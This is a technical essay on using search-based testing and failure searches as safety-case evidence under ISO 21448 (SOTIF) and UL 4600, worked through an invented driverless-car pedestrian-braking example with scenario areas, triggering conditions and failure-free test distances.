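# Search-Based Testing as Safety Evidence under ISO 21448 and UL 4600, and the Guidance Language-Model Safety Cases Lack

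## Safety arguments, failure search and the two standards

In search-based testing, an algorithm looks for failures in a machine or program by choosing each next test to make a failure more likely. Engineers use it mostly in simulation, on systems such as self-driving cars and aircraft collision avoidance, where failures are rare and a real one can kill people. The results often go into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), and UL 4600 are two standards that bear on safety cases for automated vehicles. Developers of large language models have adopted both safety cases and search-based testing, which they call automated red-teaming.

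A search either finds failures or uses up its budget without finding any. The evidential credit of either outcome is how much weight a safety argument should give it for a particular claim. This is hard to determine because the algorithm steers its tests toward failures, so they are far from a representative sample of ordinary driving.

### Claim, argument, evidence and defeater

A safety case uses an argument to connect a claim to evidence. The claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "The car brakes in time for any pedestrian who crosses its path in the city centre." The evidence is something an assessor can inspect, such as the log of 10,000 simulated crossings without a collision. The argument gives the reason for thinking that the evidence supports the claim. Here, the argument might be that the simulator reproduces what the car's camera would see,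 the simulated crossings include the dangerous ones, and a search this long would very probably have found a failure if there were one. A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, the evidence or a step in the argument.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives overly strict claims, unreliable evidence and reasoning gaps as examples of defeaters, and the braking case has one of each. "Any pedestrian" is too strict, because a person can step out too close for any car to stop. The log is unreliable if the simulator draws heavy rain as a light haze. The reasoning has a gap if the search spent most of its 10,000 tests on a small part of the range of possible scenarios. For search results, the reasoning gap tends to be the hardest to deal with, because people accept the log but disagree about what follows from it.

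Safety arguments are inductive, so a claim can be false even when all the evidence for it is sound. This is a reason to handle doubts methodically. In *Assurance 2.0*, a method for building safety cases, the team and its reviewers identify every defeater (a reason to doubt the argument) they can and gather evidence to settle whether each one holds. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team can drop a defeater from the assessment if it is refuted, but must change the argument or the system if it is sustained. The case is incomplete until the team has either dismissed each remaining doubt or openly accepted it as a residual one. In practice, according to Gohar and colleagues, engineers describe defeaters inconsistently and have no standard for documenting them.

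In a full safety case, the claim "The car brakes in time for pedestrians" would usually support a larger claim about the whole vehicle, alongside claims about steering, maintenance and much else. Some published safety cases are smaller in scope. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), for example, presents one for the machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency-braking system.

### How a failure search works

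A search needs a parameterised scenario, a simulator, a score for how close a test comes to failure, and a method for picking the next test. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) tested the Baidu Apollo driving software in one of the simplest possible scenarios. A car drives toward a target while a pedestrian crosses the road from the right, and the car must not hit the pedestrian if they are on a collision course.

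"Parameterised" means that the tester leaves some quantities open, such as the light, the car's speed, the pedestrian's walking speed and the moment they step off the kerb. Each set of values is one test. The simulator runs the test and records where everything was at each instant, and the score reduces that record to a single number.

Suppose the score is the smallest gap between car and pedestrian. In daylight, at 40 km/h, the car stops with three metres to spare. The algorithm varies the values, and one test at dusk leaves a gap of a metre and a half. It then tries more tests near that one, with a faster pedestrian or a later step off the kerb, and keeps the changes that shrink the gap until the car hits the pedestrian. A tester who drew the values at random would record the near miss at dusk as a pass and would not use it to choose later tests.

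*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) puts this in general form. The disturbances x are everything the tester can vary in the environment during a run, f(x) is the resulting sequence of states, and ψ is the safety property that sequence should satisfy. The tester designs a cost function c(x) so that c(x) ≥ ε exactly when the run satisfies ψ, for some threshold ε. The tester then searches for the x with the lowest cost, and any x with c(x) < ε is a counterexample.

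For collision avoidance, the search usually minimizes the miss distance, the closest approach between the two parties. For more complicated requirements, engineers write ψ in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "at all times" or "at some point in the next 100 seconds". They can then compute a "robustness" value, which is large when a run stays well clear of violating the requirement, small when it comes close, and negative when it violates it. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, used such requirements on a model of an emergency-braking system whose perception relied on deep neural networks. They wanted to know whether a learned component's errors can make the whole system fail. Not every error does, since a car can misread one camera frame and still avoid a crash if it reads the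 next one correctly.

These searches treat the system as a black box. The algorithm supplies inputs and observes outputs, and needs no information about the system's internals. It can therefore test large neural networks, which generally cannot be formally verified. However, a black-box search cannot ordinarily prove the absence of failures because, as Corso and colleagues point out, full coverage might take a prohibitive, possibly infinite, number of samples.

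The same machinery serves three aims, and a good deal of confusion about search results comes from mixing them up.

Falsification is a search for one counterexample to a precisely stated safety requirement, meaning any x for which f(x) violates ψ. The search ends when it finds one, regardless of how often such an x occurs in real traffic.

Adaptive stress testing seeks the most likely failure. It adds a model p(x) of how probable each course of events is in the real environment, and looks for the failing x with the highest p(x). In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), a learning agent controls the environment step by step. After each step, the system under test responds, and the simulator returns the likelihood of the agent's action and whether a failure has occurred. The agent's reward depends on both, which favours a plausible route to a collision over an implausible one, such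 as a pedestrian sprinting sideways at 30 km/h. An ordinary optimiser can do something similar if runs that pass keep their cost c(x) and runs that fail get −p(x) instead. With a positive ε, every failure then scores lower than every near miss, and the most likely failure scores lowest.

Failure probability estimation measures how often the system fails when x follows p(x). This probability is the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 when f(x) violates ψ and 0 otherwise. One failure, however well chosen, is not enough to estimate it, because the estimate has to account for every kind of failure in proportion to its frequency.

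Different methods can give very different results for the same car. Suppose, as an invented example, that a car fails in three kinds of crossing, which occur once in 100,000 crossings, once in a million and once in ten million. Falsification may return a case of the rarest kind and stop. Adaptive stress testing should usually return a case of the most common kind, but not always, because it maximises the likelihood of a single run rather than of a whole kind. A good estimate of the failure rate would be about 11 per million crossings, the sum of all three. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the possible failures unexplored.

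Results from search-based testing have already helped a safety-critical system through certification. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, the next-generation collision avoidance system for aircraft. It found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the team reported to the system's developers. A second set of tests compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system, and gave additional confidence that ACAS X would be a significant improvement. The results contributed to the certification case, and RTCA, an American aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X. Both uses of the results were fairly restrained. The first gave the developers failures to examine, and the second compared ACAS X with a known baseline, which is easier to support than a claim that the system is safe.

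### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in June 2022 to replace a preliminary specification from 2019. The standard covers harm caused by vehicles in which nothing has broken. For example, a working camera that cannot pick out a dark coat at dusk has a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in specification or performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour. An older series, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a dead camera.

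ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) explicitly covers emergency intervention systems and driving automation from level 1 (driver assistance) to level 5 (full automation). It excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. It does cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep when they should be supervising.

ISO describes ISO 21448 as "a general argument framework and guidance", and most of the standard concerns activities. The developer specifies the function, identifies hazards and sets a criterion for acceptable risk. The developer then looks for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, and changes the design. Next, the developer plans the testing, which can include simulation, and evaluates the known scenarios before the unknown ones. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*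 (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists four scenario areas, formed by combining known or unknown with hazardous or not hazardous. A recommendation on release follows the evaluation, and monitoring continues once the vehicle is on the road. Each stage produces documents that can be used to build a safety argument.

The 2022 first edition of ISO 21448 remains the one to work from because the revision is still at an early stage. DIN's *Road vehicles*, the German standards institute's project page, gives 14 October 2025 as the start date. In June 2026, ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, the French-language entry for the second edition, listed it at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project, with the same scope summary as the first edition.

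UL 4600 is an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, especially driverless cars. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) developed it with Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, and published it in April 2020. A second edition followed in March 2022. The third edition, published a year later, is still the most recent. It added trucks, as UL Standards & Engagement announced in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL (2019) also released the voting draft for personal use, and most of its text is identical to the first edition.

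UL 4600 requires a safety case and sets criteria for judging it. Each clause states a requirement and then lists prompts, which are topics the developer should consider to avoid overlooking something important. "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it," Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL (2020) also stated at publication that the standard defines no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable levels of risk.

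According to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, experts within the development team make the substantive technical assessment. An independent assessor, who may work for the same company, mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Koopman calls UL 4600 an umbrella framework into which other standards fit, so a developer can carry out the activities of ISO 21448 and include the results in a safety case that an assessor judges against UL 4600.

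ISO 21448 suits ordinary automatic emergency braking well because the system backs up a human driver. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (third edition, 2023) fits less well. It assumes that no human supervises the driving and leaves the driver's vigilance and responsibilities out of scope, though it says that portions might help with less automated vehicles.

### Two runs of 10,000 simulations

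The running example uses a driverless car so that both standards apply. The car operates in a city centre, by day and by night, and its automatic emergency-braking system intervenes when the ordinary driving software has failed to act in time. The developer wants to show that this system prevents the car from hitting crossing pedestrians it could have stopped for. In the scenario, a pedestrian crosses from the right. The score is the smallest gap between car and pedestrian, and the budget is 10,000 simulations. All the figures are invented.

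Run one finds 40 collisions, in three clusters of similar circumstances. In 28 the pedestrian wears dark clothes at dusk, in nine a low sun shines into the camera, and in three the pedestrian is pushing a bicycle. A search algorithm returns to a weak spot once it has found one, so 40 collisions do not mean 40 separate defects, and the cluster sizes do not rank the car's faults. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) found that the collisions produced by an existing search tool, AV-Fuzzer, were mostly of one type.

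The developer repairs the system by retraining the pedestrian detector on images of all three circumstances and lowering the confidence it needs to trigger braking. Run two repeats the search on the repaired system with the same scenario, simulator, score, algorithm and budget. It finds no collisions. A search that uses up its budget without finding a failure is called a null result.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) recounts that the emergency-braking example in ISO 21448 concerns unintended braking, where the system brakes for something that is not there and a following car hits it from behind. A detector with a lower confidence threshold may well cause this more often. Neither run would reveal it, because the score measures only the gap to the pedestrian.

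After run one, the developer could write in the safety case that "the system can hit a pedestrian at dusk", which seems modest, although the collisions happened in a simulator. Using the same log to write that "the system fails in 0.4% of crossings" would be a very different claim, because it states how often the system fails. After run two, the developer could write that a search of 10,000 simulations found no collision, that the repair removed the three weaknesses, that few weaknesses of any kind remain, or that the car is acceptably safe around pedestrians. Corso and colleagues say that a system counts as safe when adequate exploration has found no failure. The developer has to argue whether 10,000 simulations were adequate, and for which of those four claims.

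## Unknown hazardous scenarios and what a found failure changes

Run one revealed that the car could hit a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk, which nobody on the development team had known. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios partly by whether the developer knows about them, so the discovery changes how the developer must treat the dusk crossing, even before anyone repairs the car.

### The four scenario areas

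Patel and colleagues number the standard's four areas of scenarios: known and not hazardous (area 1), known and hazardous (area 2), unknown and hazardous (area 3), and unknown and not hazardous (area 4). A scenario is unknown if the developer has not yet identified it, and hazardous if it would cause hazardous behaviour in the system under test. The same dusk crossing can therefore belong to area 2 for one car and to area 1 for another with a better camera.

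In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) examined what road traffic data ISO 21448 calls for. They report that the developer must explicitly evaluate the risk from known scenarios and use statistics-based testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. Run one was a steered search, so it was not statistics-based in this sense.

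The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, but risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how badly it can hurt someone. In the earlier example of a car that fails in three kinds of crossing, fixing the car's behavior in the rarest kind removes a third of the hazardous kinds but less than 1% of the failures.

### From triggering condition to harm

The standard's causal chain starts with a triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario that activates a functional insufficiency. In an example from ISO (2022), an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake, and the functional insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception.

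A specification is insufficient if, for example, it omits an uncommon road sign that the car will meet, and performance is insufficient if, for example, a sensor's range is too short. Run one may have found both types. The dark clothes probably exposed a limit in the detector's performance. The pedestrians with bicycles may have exposed a gap in the requirements, if these covered pedestrians and cyclists but not people pushing bicycles. More training images might fix either failure, but the second also needs a new requirement, because without one the next version of the detector could fail in the same way.

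When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one component, that component produces a bad output, as when the detector reports an empty road for two seconds. The bad output may be enough to make the whole vehicle behave hazardously, for example by failing to brake, or it may do so only in combination with another component's weakness. The hazardous behaviour creates a hazard, a potential source of harm. Whether harm follows depends on the rest of the scenario, such as whether someone is in front of the car, and on whether anyone can still prevent the collision, perhaps by jumping back.

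In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency rely on it. They propose defining a hazard as a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

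A tester has to settle this question before starting a search, because the score needs a threshold for failure. Run one counted only collisions as failures, so a car that passed 20 centimetres from a pedestrian without braking counted as safe. Under the proposed definition, that near miss could well be hazardous behaviour. Putze and colleagues give the example of a car following a truck with sheets of ice on its roof, which is already behaving hazardously if it does not adjust its distance, whether or not any ice falls. With a threshold based on this definition, the same simulations in run one would have produced more than 40 failures.

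### One cluster through the standard

The largest cluster in the first run contained 28 collisions with pedestrians in dark clothes at dusk. The search output for each collision is a list of parameter values and a record of the crash. Clause 7 of ISO 21448 calls for the developer to identify the functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions behind such collisions.

In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) analyzed the emergency brake of a robot vehicle with four lidar sensors in this way. They started with a simple scenario in which the robot drives toward a stationary object on a dry one-way road in clear weather. They then added one adverse condition at a time and asked which part of the system it would affect. Heavy snow could shorten the lidar's range so that the robot detected the object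 too late. Heavy fog could be detected as an object and trigger the brake unnecessarily. Heavy rain could lengthen the braking distance.

The rain case shows how a system can fail although every part works as designed. The robot brakes when the object is closer than

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)² / 2b,

where v is its speed, ρ its response time, a the most it could accelerate during that time, and b the braking it can count on. At 50 km/h, with a response time of one second, a = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s², d is about 40 metres. Suppose that wet asphalt reduces the braking to 3 m/s². Even if the robot holds a constant speed while it responds, it now needs about 46 metres to stop, and it hits the object.

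Expósito Jiménez and colleagues reasoned from conditions to possible failures, but after a search the analysts have to reason back from 28 crashes to a cause. They could rerun the crashes with one value changed at a time. If the car stops for a pedestrian in a light coat at dusk, and also for one in a dark coat at noon, the triggering condition is the combination of dark clothes and low light. The detector's output might show that its confidence stayed below the braking threshold until it was too late to stop.

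Until the analysts have established this, the standard's term is a "potential" triggering condition. The caution is useful because the failure may come from the simulator. If the simulator renders dark cloth darker than a real camera would record it, the real car may not have this weakness.

Clause 7 also covers whether the system's response is acceptable, for which Putze and colleagues report two conditions. The risk of a hazardous event must be below the acceptance criterion, which sets the limit of tolerable risk, and there must be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk" for specific road users. Under the second condition, a developer who knows about the dusk collisions cannot average them against thousands of safe crossings, because people in dark clothes may bear an unreasonable risk even if the average pedestrian does not. A single credible collision is therefore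 a defeater of the claim that the car is safe around pedestrians until the developer has dealt with it.

Clause 8 covers the changes a developer can make, including modifying the system, restricting its function and handing control to someone else. The developer in the example modified the system, but it could also have limited the car's speed at dusk. As *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* explains, the process then restarts with the revised specification and design. The developer therefore has to identify hazards again, and should notice that the detector's lower confidence threshold adds a danger of braking for nothing, which run two could not measure.

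Clause 9 covers the test strategy, for which the developer chooses a combination of methods, justifies the effort for each and considers whether the tests cover enough of the relevant scenario space. The strategy can draw on databases of earlier test cases, so the 28 collisions would naturally become regression tests, which the team repeats after every change. In a white paper on one of its own systems, the car-parts supplier Bosch describes using test drives for normal driving and certain corner cases, and randomised simulations for degraded environments and varying sensor data quality. For rare triggering conditions that the test drives do not cover, Bosch analyses how faults could combine and injects faults to check the effects.

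The dusk crossing is now a known scenario, so the developer evaluates it under clause 10, which covers tests of sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system. Repeating the original 28 collisions would be a weak test of the repair, because the developer retrained the detector on images of the same circumstances. New combinations of coat, light and speed would be more informative, and some of the tests should use a real camera.

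If the repaired car still fails in some dusk crossings, the developer needs to know how often such crossings occur. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the remaining risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable under clause 10 if their probability meets the validation targets, which are measurable test goals derived from the acceptance criterion. The steered search cannot provide this probability, so the developer needs traffic data.

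Even with traffic data, the estimate can be wrong. Suppose 5% of crossings happen at dusk and 20% of pedestrians wear dark clothes, averaged over the year. Multiplying the two suggests that 1% of crossings are made at dusk by pedestrians in dark clothes. But in winter, dusk coincides with the evening rush hour, when perhaps half of pedestrians wear dark coats, so the correct figure would be 2.5%. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that ISO 21448 requires developers to account for this dependence between scenarios and triggering conditions if they use exposure to a scenario to argue for a lower risk.

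Run one moved a hazardous scenario from area 3 to area 2, provided the simulator was right about it. If the repair works, the scenario moves on to area 1. The log supports the claim that the old system had this weakness. Together with the later tests, it also supports the claim that the new system no longer has the weakness under the conditions tested.

Readers cannot tell from the log how many hazardous scenarios remain in area 3. Run one could have produced the same three clusters whether the car had three weaknesses or 300. A large number of failures found may come from an effective search or from a bad car. The repair can also add to area 3, because the retrained detector may fail in crossings that the old one handled well.

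### The methods for unknown scenarios

The objective of Clause 11 is to show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, meaning the risk left after safety measures, meets the acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence". ISO's 2021 draft called the clause "Evaluation of unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3)", but the published title drops "hazardous". The new title fits the work better because a tester exploring unknown scenarios cannot tell in advance which are hazardous.

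The clause is only about two pages long. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, report that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk. The standard provides no method or metric for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. The methods described in published analyses differ mainly in how testers choose the next scenario, and that choice determines what the results can support.

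In long-term fleet testing, the car encounters ordinary traffic situations as they arise. The failure rate per kilometre therefore directly estimates how often the car fails, as long as the fleet drives in the same places and conditions as the final product. However, rare failures take a very long time to appear. Real-world scenario exploration also happens on the road. If a team chooses its routes to meet unusual situations, its aim is closer to that of a search, and its failure rate no longer represents ordinary driving.

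Another suggested method is to vary the parameters of a scenario, either randomly or systematically. Random variation is a form of sampling, so it can estimate the failure rate if the tester draws the values from their real distribution, but not if the tester makes every light level and walking speed equally likely.

Systematic variation comes closest to search-based testing. A grid that tries every speed in steps of 5 km/h is systematic, and an optimiser arguably is too. But in Reichenbächer and colleagues' paraphrase, the method varies parameters to cover a diverse set of real-world scenarios. An optimiser that returns to dusk 28 times does not do this. The developer could list run one under this method, but would have to show separately that the tests were diverse.

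None of these analyses reports that the standard ranks the methods or specifies how much each should count. Putze and colleagues found that its requirements, meaning statements that use "shall", appear only in the "Objectives" part of each clause. They consider the standard sparse in requirements compared with UL 4600 and the aerospace standards. The methods are therefore suggestions, and the developer has to justify its choice. If a safety case included 10,000 steered simulations and 10,000 kilometres of fleet driving, ISO 21448 would give the assessor no rule for weighing one against the other.

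A search alone still cannot meet the objectives. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, all verification and validation activities together must cover the possible scenario space representatively. A search that deliberately concentrates on likely failures cannot do that. An assessor could reasonably accept run one as part of the exploration of unknown scenarios, but should ask for other evidence that the remaining risk is low.

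Developers will discover some unknown scenarios only after release. Clause 13 requires a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, and the developer may have to reconsider its risk evaluation if a new triggering condition appears. Onboard recorders can save the scenarios in which an emergency system reacted. They would record a late but successful braking at dusk, but might miss an encounter with a pedestrian whom the car never detected, unless something else triggered the recording.

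### Unknown to whom?

ISO notes that an insufficiency can be "known or unknown at a given point in the system lifecycle". This ties knowledge to a date but does not specify whose knowledge counts or how detailed it has to be. A developer needs to decide both, as some awkward cases show.

Suppose the search also varies the weather and finds a collision in heavy snow, which is outside the car's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions it was designed for. Patel and colleagues describe the four areas as a classification of scenarios within the ODD, which would leave this collision out. But *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* points out that the standard's hazard analysis is explicitly not limited to the ODD. Birkemeyer and colleagues also call for tests on both sides of the ODD boundary, to check that the system can detect whether it is inside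 the ODD.

ISO 21448 treats a driver activating a system outside its ODD as direct misuse, and therefore as a potential triggering condition. A driverless car has no driver to do this, but snow can start mid-trip. A simulated collision in snow is relevant if the car could still be driving at that point. In that case, the weakness to look for is in whatever should have made the car stop in time, and the pedestrian detector may matter less. If the simulator placed the car in snow with its weather monitoring off, the collision is only a reason to rerun the test with the monitoring on.

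When a search finds many versions of the same problem, the number of discoveries depends on the level of detail used to count them. Suppose that all 40 collisions in run one had involved dark clothes at dusk, with small differences in speed and timing. Birkemeyer and colleagues distinguish a logical scenario, which gives ranges of values, from a concrete scenario, which fixes each value. Nobody had run any of the 40 concrete scenarios before, so one could claim 40 discoveries. Counting by triggering condition gives one discovery, which is the better count for evidential credit because the team could have predicted most of the other collisions from the first. The other 39 still help the team work out how dark the clothes must be and at what speeds the car fails.

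Collisions in similar circumstances can also have different causes. In one collision at dusk, the detector may have missed the pedestrian, while in another it may have detected the pedestrian but the tracking software confused them with a lamppost. Retraining the detector would fix only the first problem. The developer should therefore treat the original clusters as provisional and regroup the collisions by cause after analysing them.

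A search can also find failures that depend on a physically impossible scene. For example, a simulator that allows solid objects to pass through each other might produce a pedestrian whose body overlaps with a parked van. This cannot happen in traffic, so it adds no risk, and the developer should not count it as an unknown hazardous scenario. The weakness behind the failure may still be real, though. If the detector failed because it could see only half of the pedestrian, it could also fail when someone steps out from behind a van. Birkemeyer and colleagues say that scenarios created by optimisation must be validated to establish that they represent the real world. Here, the team should try to reproduce the failure with a pedestrian who is partly hidden in a physically possible way.

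Finally, suppose the supplier recorded the camera's weakness in low sun two years ago but never told the car's developer. Birkemeyer and colleagues observe that no objective definition separates known from unknown scenarios, and that each party may have its own database. Here the developer is making the safety claim and did not know about the scenario, so run one did move it out of area 3. But rediscovering a weakness that others had already recorded is poor evidence that the search can find weaknesses nobody has recorded. It also reveals a communication problem between the two companies that more simulation will not solve.

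A safety case that credits a search with finding unknown scenarios should state to whom they were unknown and as of what date. It should also state whether it counts concrete scenarios or triggering conditions.

### Can scenario generators find them?

Researchers often cite ISO 21448 as a reason for developing new ways to generate test scenarios. Birkemeyer and colleagues asked whether the resulting scenarios meet the standard's requirements. They derived two: the scenarios should model the whole ODD and foreseeable misuse, and they should help reduce the set of unknown hazardous scenarios.

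Their search for articles published before 2023 returned 892 results, of which 159 were relevant. The most common generators were data-driven, meaning they reconstructed or varied recorded traffic. Others optimised a score, systematically combined the elements of a scenario, or relied on experts. Purely random generation was rare.

None of the automated generators modelled the real world completely. The reviewers divided each scenario into five levels: the road, its equipment, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving road users, and the weather. Optimisation methods concentrated on moving road users. Even generators that addressed all five levels left out things a car could meet, such as gravel, yellow lane markings, a broken bulb in a traffic light or snow. Completeness is a demanding test because a generator fails it by missing a single item. The reviewers accept that a generator could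 cover a limited ODD.

Optimisation did better on the second requirement, mostly producing hazardous scenarios, because it usually takes the system under test into account. Like falsification, however, it can repeatedly find the same kind of failure. Methods that combine scenario elements explore more widely but do not specifically search for failures. The review concludes that no existing technique meets both requirements and recommends combining techniques.

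The reviewers also classified generated scenarios as known if they came from real-world observations, an existing database or an expert's design, and as unknown otherwise. This rule is practical for sorting 159 articles, but it depends on where a scenario came from rather than on what anyone knows. If an optimiser picks a walking speed that nobody has tried, the scenario counts as unknown even if any engineer could have predicted the result. A strange event in years of recorded traffic counts as known even if nobody has looked at it.

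Run one varied the conditions of a crossing that a person had already described, so it could find surprising combinations of light, clothing and speed. It could not have found a failure caused by gravel, because none of its parameters represented gravel. To find that kind of unknown, a developer needs to discover new parameters, for example through road driving, accident reports or an analysis of the system's design.

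In *A Systematic Approach for Creation of SOTIF's Unknown Unsafe Scenarios*, Singh, van Hassel and colleagues (2024) tried to target unknown scenarios directly. Their method records traffic in important parts of the ODD, such as intersections. It represents the road layout as a graph and turns the recorded behaviour into distributions of quantities such as speed and position within the lane. An optimiser then searches for scenarios based on their criticality, a proprietary measure of their "unexpectedness", and their probability under the recorded distributions. Singh and colleagues applied the method to one intersection and reported the unknown unsafe scenarios it identified.

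Including probability improves on plain falsification here, because a likely hazardous scenario adds more risk than an equally severe but unlikely one. The claim that the scenarios were unknown is harder to judge. A formula assigns each scenario an unexpectedness score, but whether a scenario is unknown under ISO 21448 depends on what the developer has identified. A scenario with a high score could already be in the developer's accident database, and something ordinary with a low score, such as a dark coat at dusk, could still surprise the whole team. An outside assessor cannot check how well the score matches the developer's knowledge if the formula is secret.

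A simpler check would be for the team to list every triggering condition it can think of before the search begins, then count a failure as unknown only if its cause is not on the list. In the running example, the list would probably have included low sun but might not have included a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

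## Residual risk and why a search does not measure it directly

A developer can learn from a list of triggering conditions what can go wrong, but not how often it will. Residual risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so the developer of the repaired car needs a figure such as collisions per million kilometres, whereas runs one and two produced only collisions per simulation.

### From an acceptance criterion to a validation target

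An acceptance criterion sets the limit of tolerable risk. ISO gives the example of one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. The criterion does not specify any tests, so the developer translates it into one or more validation targets. One of ISO's examples is an endurance run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour. If the system reaches the targets, the developer can argue that it meets the criterion.

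Annex C of ISO 21448 works through an example for an emergency-braking system that sometimes brakes unnecessarily. Daniel Betschinske and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt retraced the calculation in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. The benchmark is that the system must not brake unnecessarily more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. To calculate that rate, the developer divides the total distance driven by all vehicles in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year. In an invented country with 500 billion kilometres driven and 500,000 such collisions, the result is one collision per million kilometres.

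The annex recommends a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the collisions, which makes the criterion stricter. The developer can tighten it further with a safety factor. Another factor corrects for rear-end collisions in which the driver in front had a good reason to brake.

Betschinske and colleagues point out that the benchmark is strict because it treats every instance of unintended braking as a collision, when most do not end in one. They also note that it is too lenient if the goal is for the system to cause no more collisions than it prevents, because no emergency brake prevents every rear-end collision.

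The strictness is easier to correct. Annex C.2 splits the accepted rate of harm, A, into four factors:

A = R × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C).

R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour (HB). The other factors are the probabilities that someone is exposed to it (E), that nobody can then control the situation (C), and that the resulting injury is severe enough to count (S). Suppose the hazardous behaviour is unintended braking, and the developer accepts one injury per 10 million kilometres. Another car is close behind in half of all unintended brakings, its driver cannot avoid a collision in 40% of those cases, and half of the collisions injure someone. The product of these three probabilities is 0.1, so the system may brake unintentionally at most once per million kilometres. Because this limit is ten times the accepted injury rate, a test for unintended braking can be ten times shorter than a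 test for injuries.

Putze and colleagues found three faults in this formula. First, its conditions are incomplete, since the severity of an injury can depend on how hard the car braked as well as on whether the driver behind lost control. Second, it covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several may cause the same injury. If needless braking and swerving each cause injuries at the full accepted rate, the total is twice that rate. Third, the annex assumes that the three probabilities are known from field data, but they can depend on the system. A car whose route planner prefers highways will have different traffic behind it from one that stays in the city.

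They also object to the terms. The standard does not define "hazardous behaviour", so even "safety of the intended functionality" has no clear definition. It applies acceptance criteria to harm in some places and to hazards, hazardous events or hazardous behaviour in others. The difference matters because a limit of one event per million kilometres is much stricter if an event is a failure to brake than if it is an injury.

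In her slides for *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze (2023) adds that the standard's initial risk evaluation treats severity and controllability as yes-or-no questions and leaves out exposure, with no general reason why this is enough. At that stage, a behaviour that can bruise someone therefore gets the same rating as one that can kill. Putze and colleagues accept a qualitative evaluation early in development, but they note that none of the standard's clauses on hazards, triggering conditions or test strategy requires the developer to quantify risk. The calculations below are for developers who have chosen to quantify it.

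The running example concerns a different hazardous behaviour, failing to brake for a pedestrian, so it needs its own benchmark. We assume the developer has set a limit of one collision caused by this failure per million kilometres.

### The failure-free distance

The simplest validation target is a distance the car must drive without an event. To calculate it, the annex assumes that events follow a Poisson distribution, meaning they happen one at a time, independently, and at a constant average rate.

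Let A be the accepted rate per kilometre and τ the test distance. A car that is exactly at the limit will have Aτ events on average, and the probability that it has none is e^(−Aτ). The developer wants this probability to be no higher than α, the tolerated chance that such a car passes by luck. Setting e^(−Aτ) equal to α and solving for τ gives

τ = −ln(α) / A.

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one event per million kilometres, the car must drive about 3 million kilometres without an event, because α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3.0.

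ISO 21448 uses α for the confidence level itself, so it takes the logarithm of 1 − α. Someone who uses that definition and puts α = 0.95 into the formula above will get 51,000 kilometres, which is almost 60 times too short.

The annex's example uses a confidence level of 67%, for which 1.1 million kilometres is enough. At 99%, the distance rises to 4.6 million kilometres. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard does not prescribe a level, so an assessor should check which one the developer chose and why.

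"95% confidence" means that a car at the limit would pass 5% of the time, and a worse car less often. It does not mean that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being acceptable, because that chance also depends on how good the tested cars were.

The test also often fails cars that are better than required. A car three times better than required has one event per 3 million kilometres on average, so it passes only 37% of the time. It would need to be about 28 times better than required to have a 90% chance of passing.

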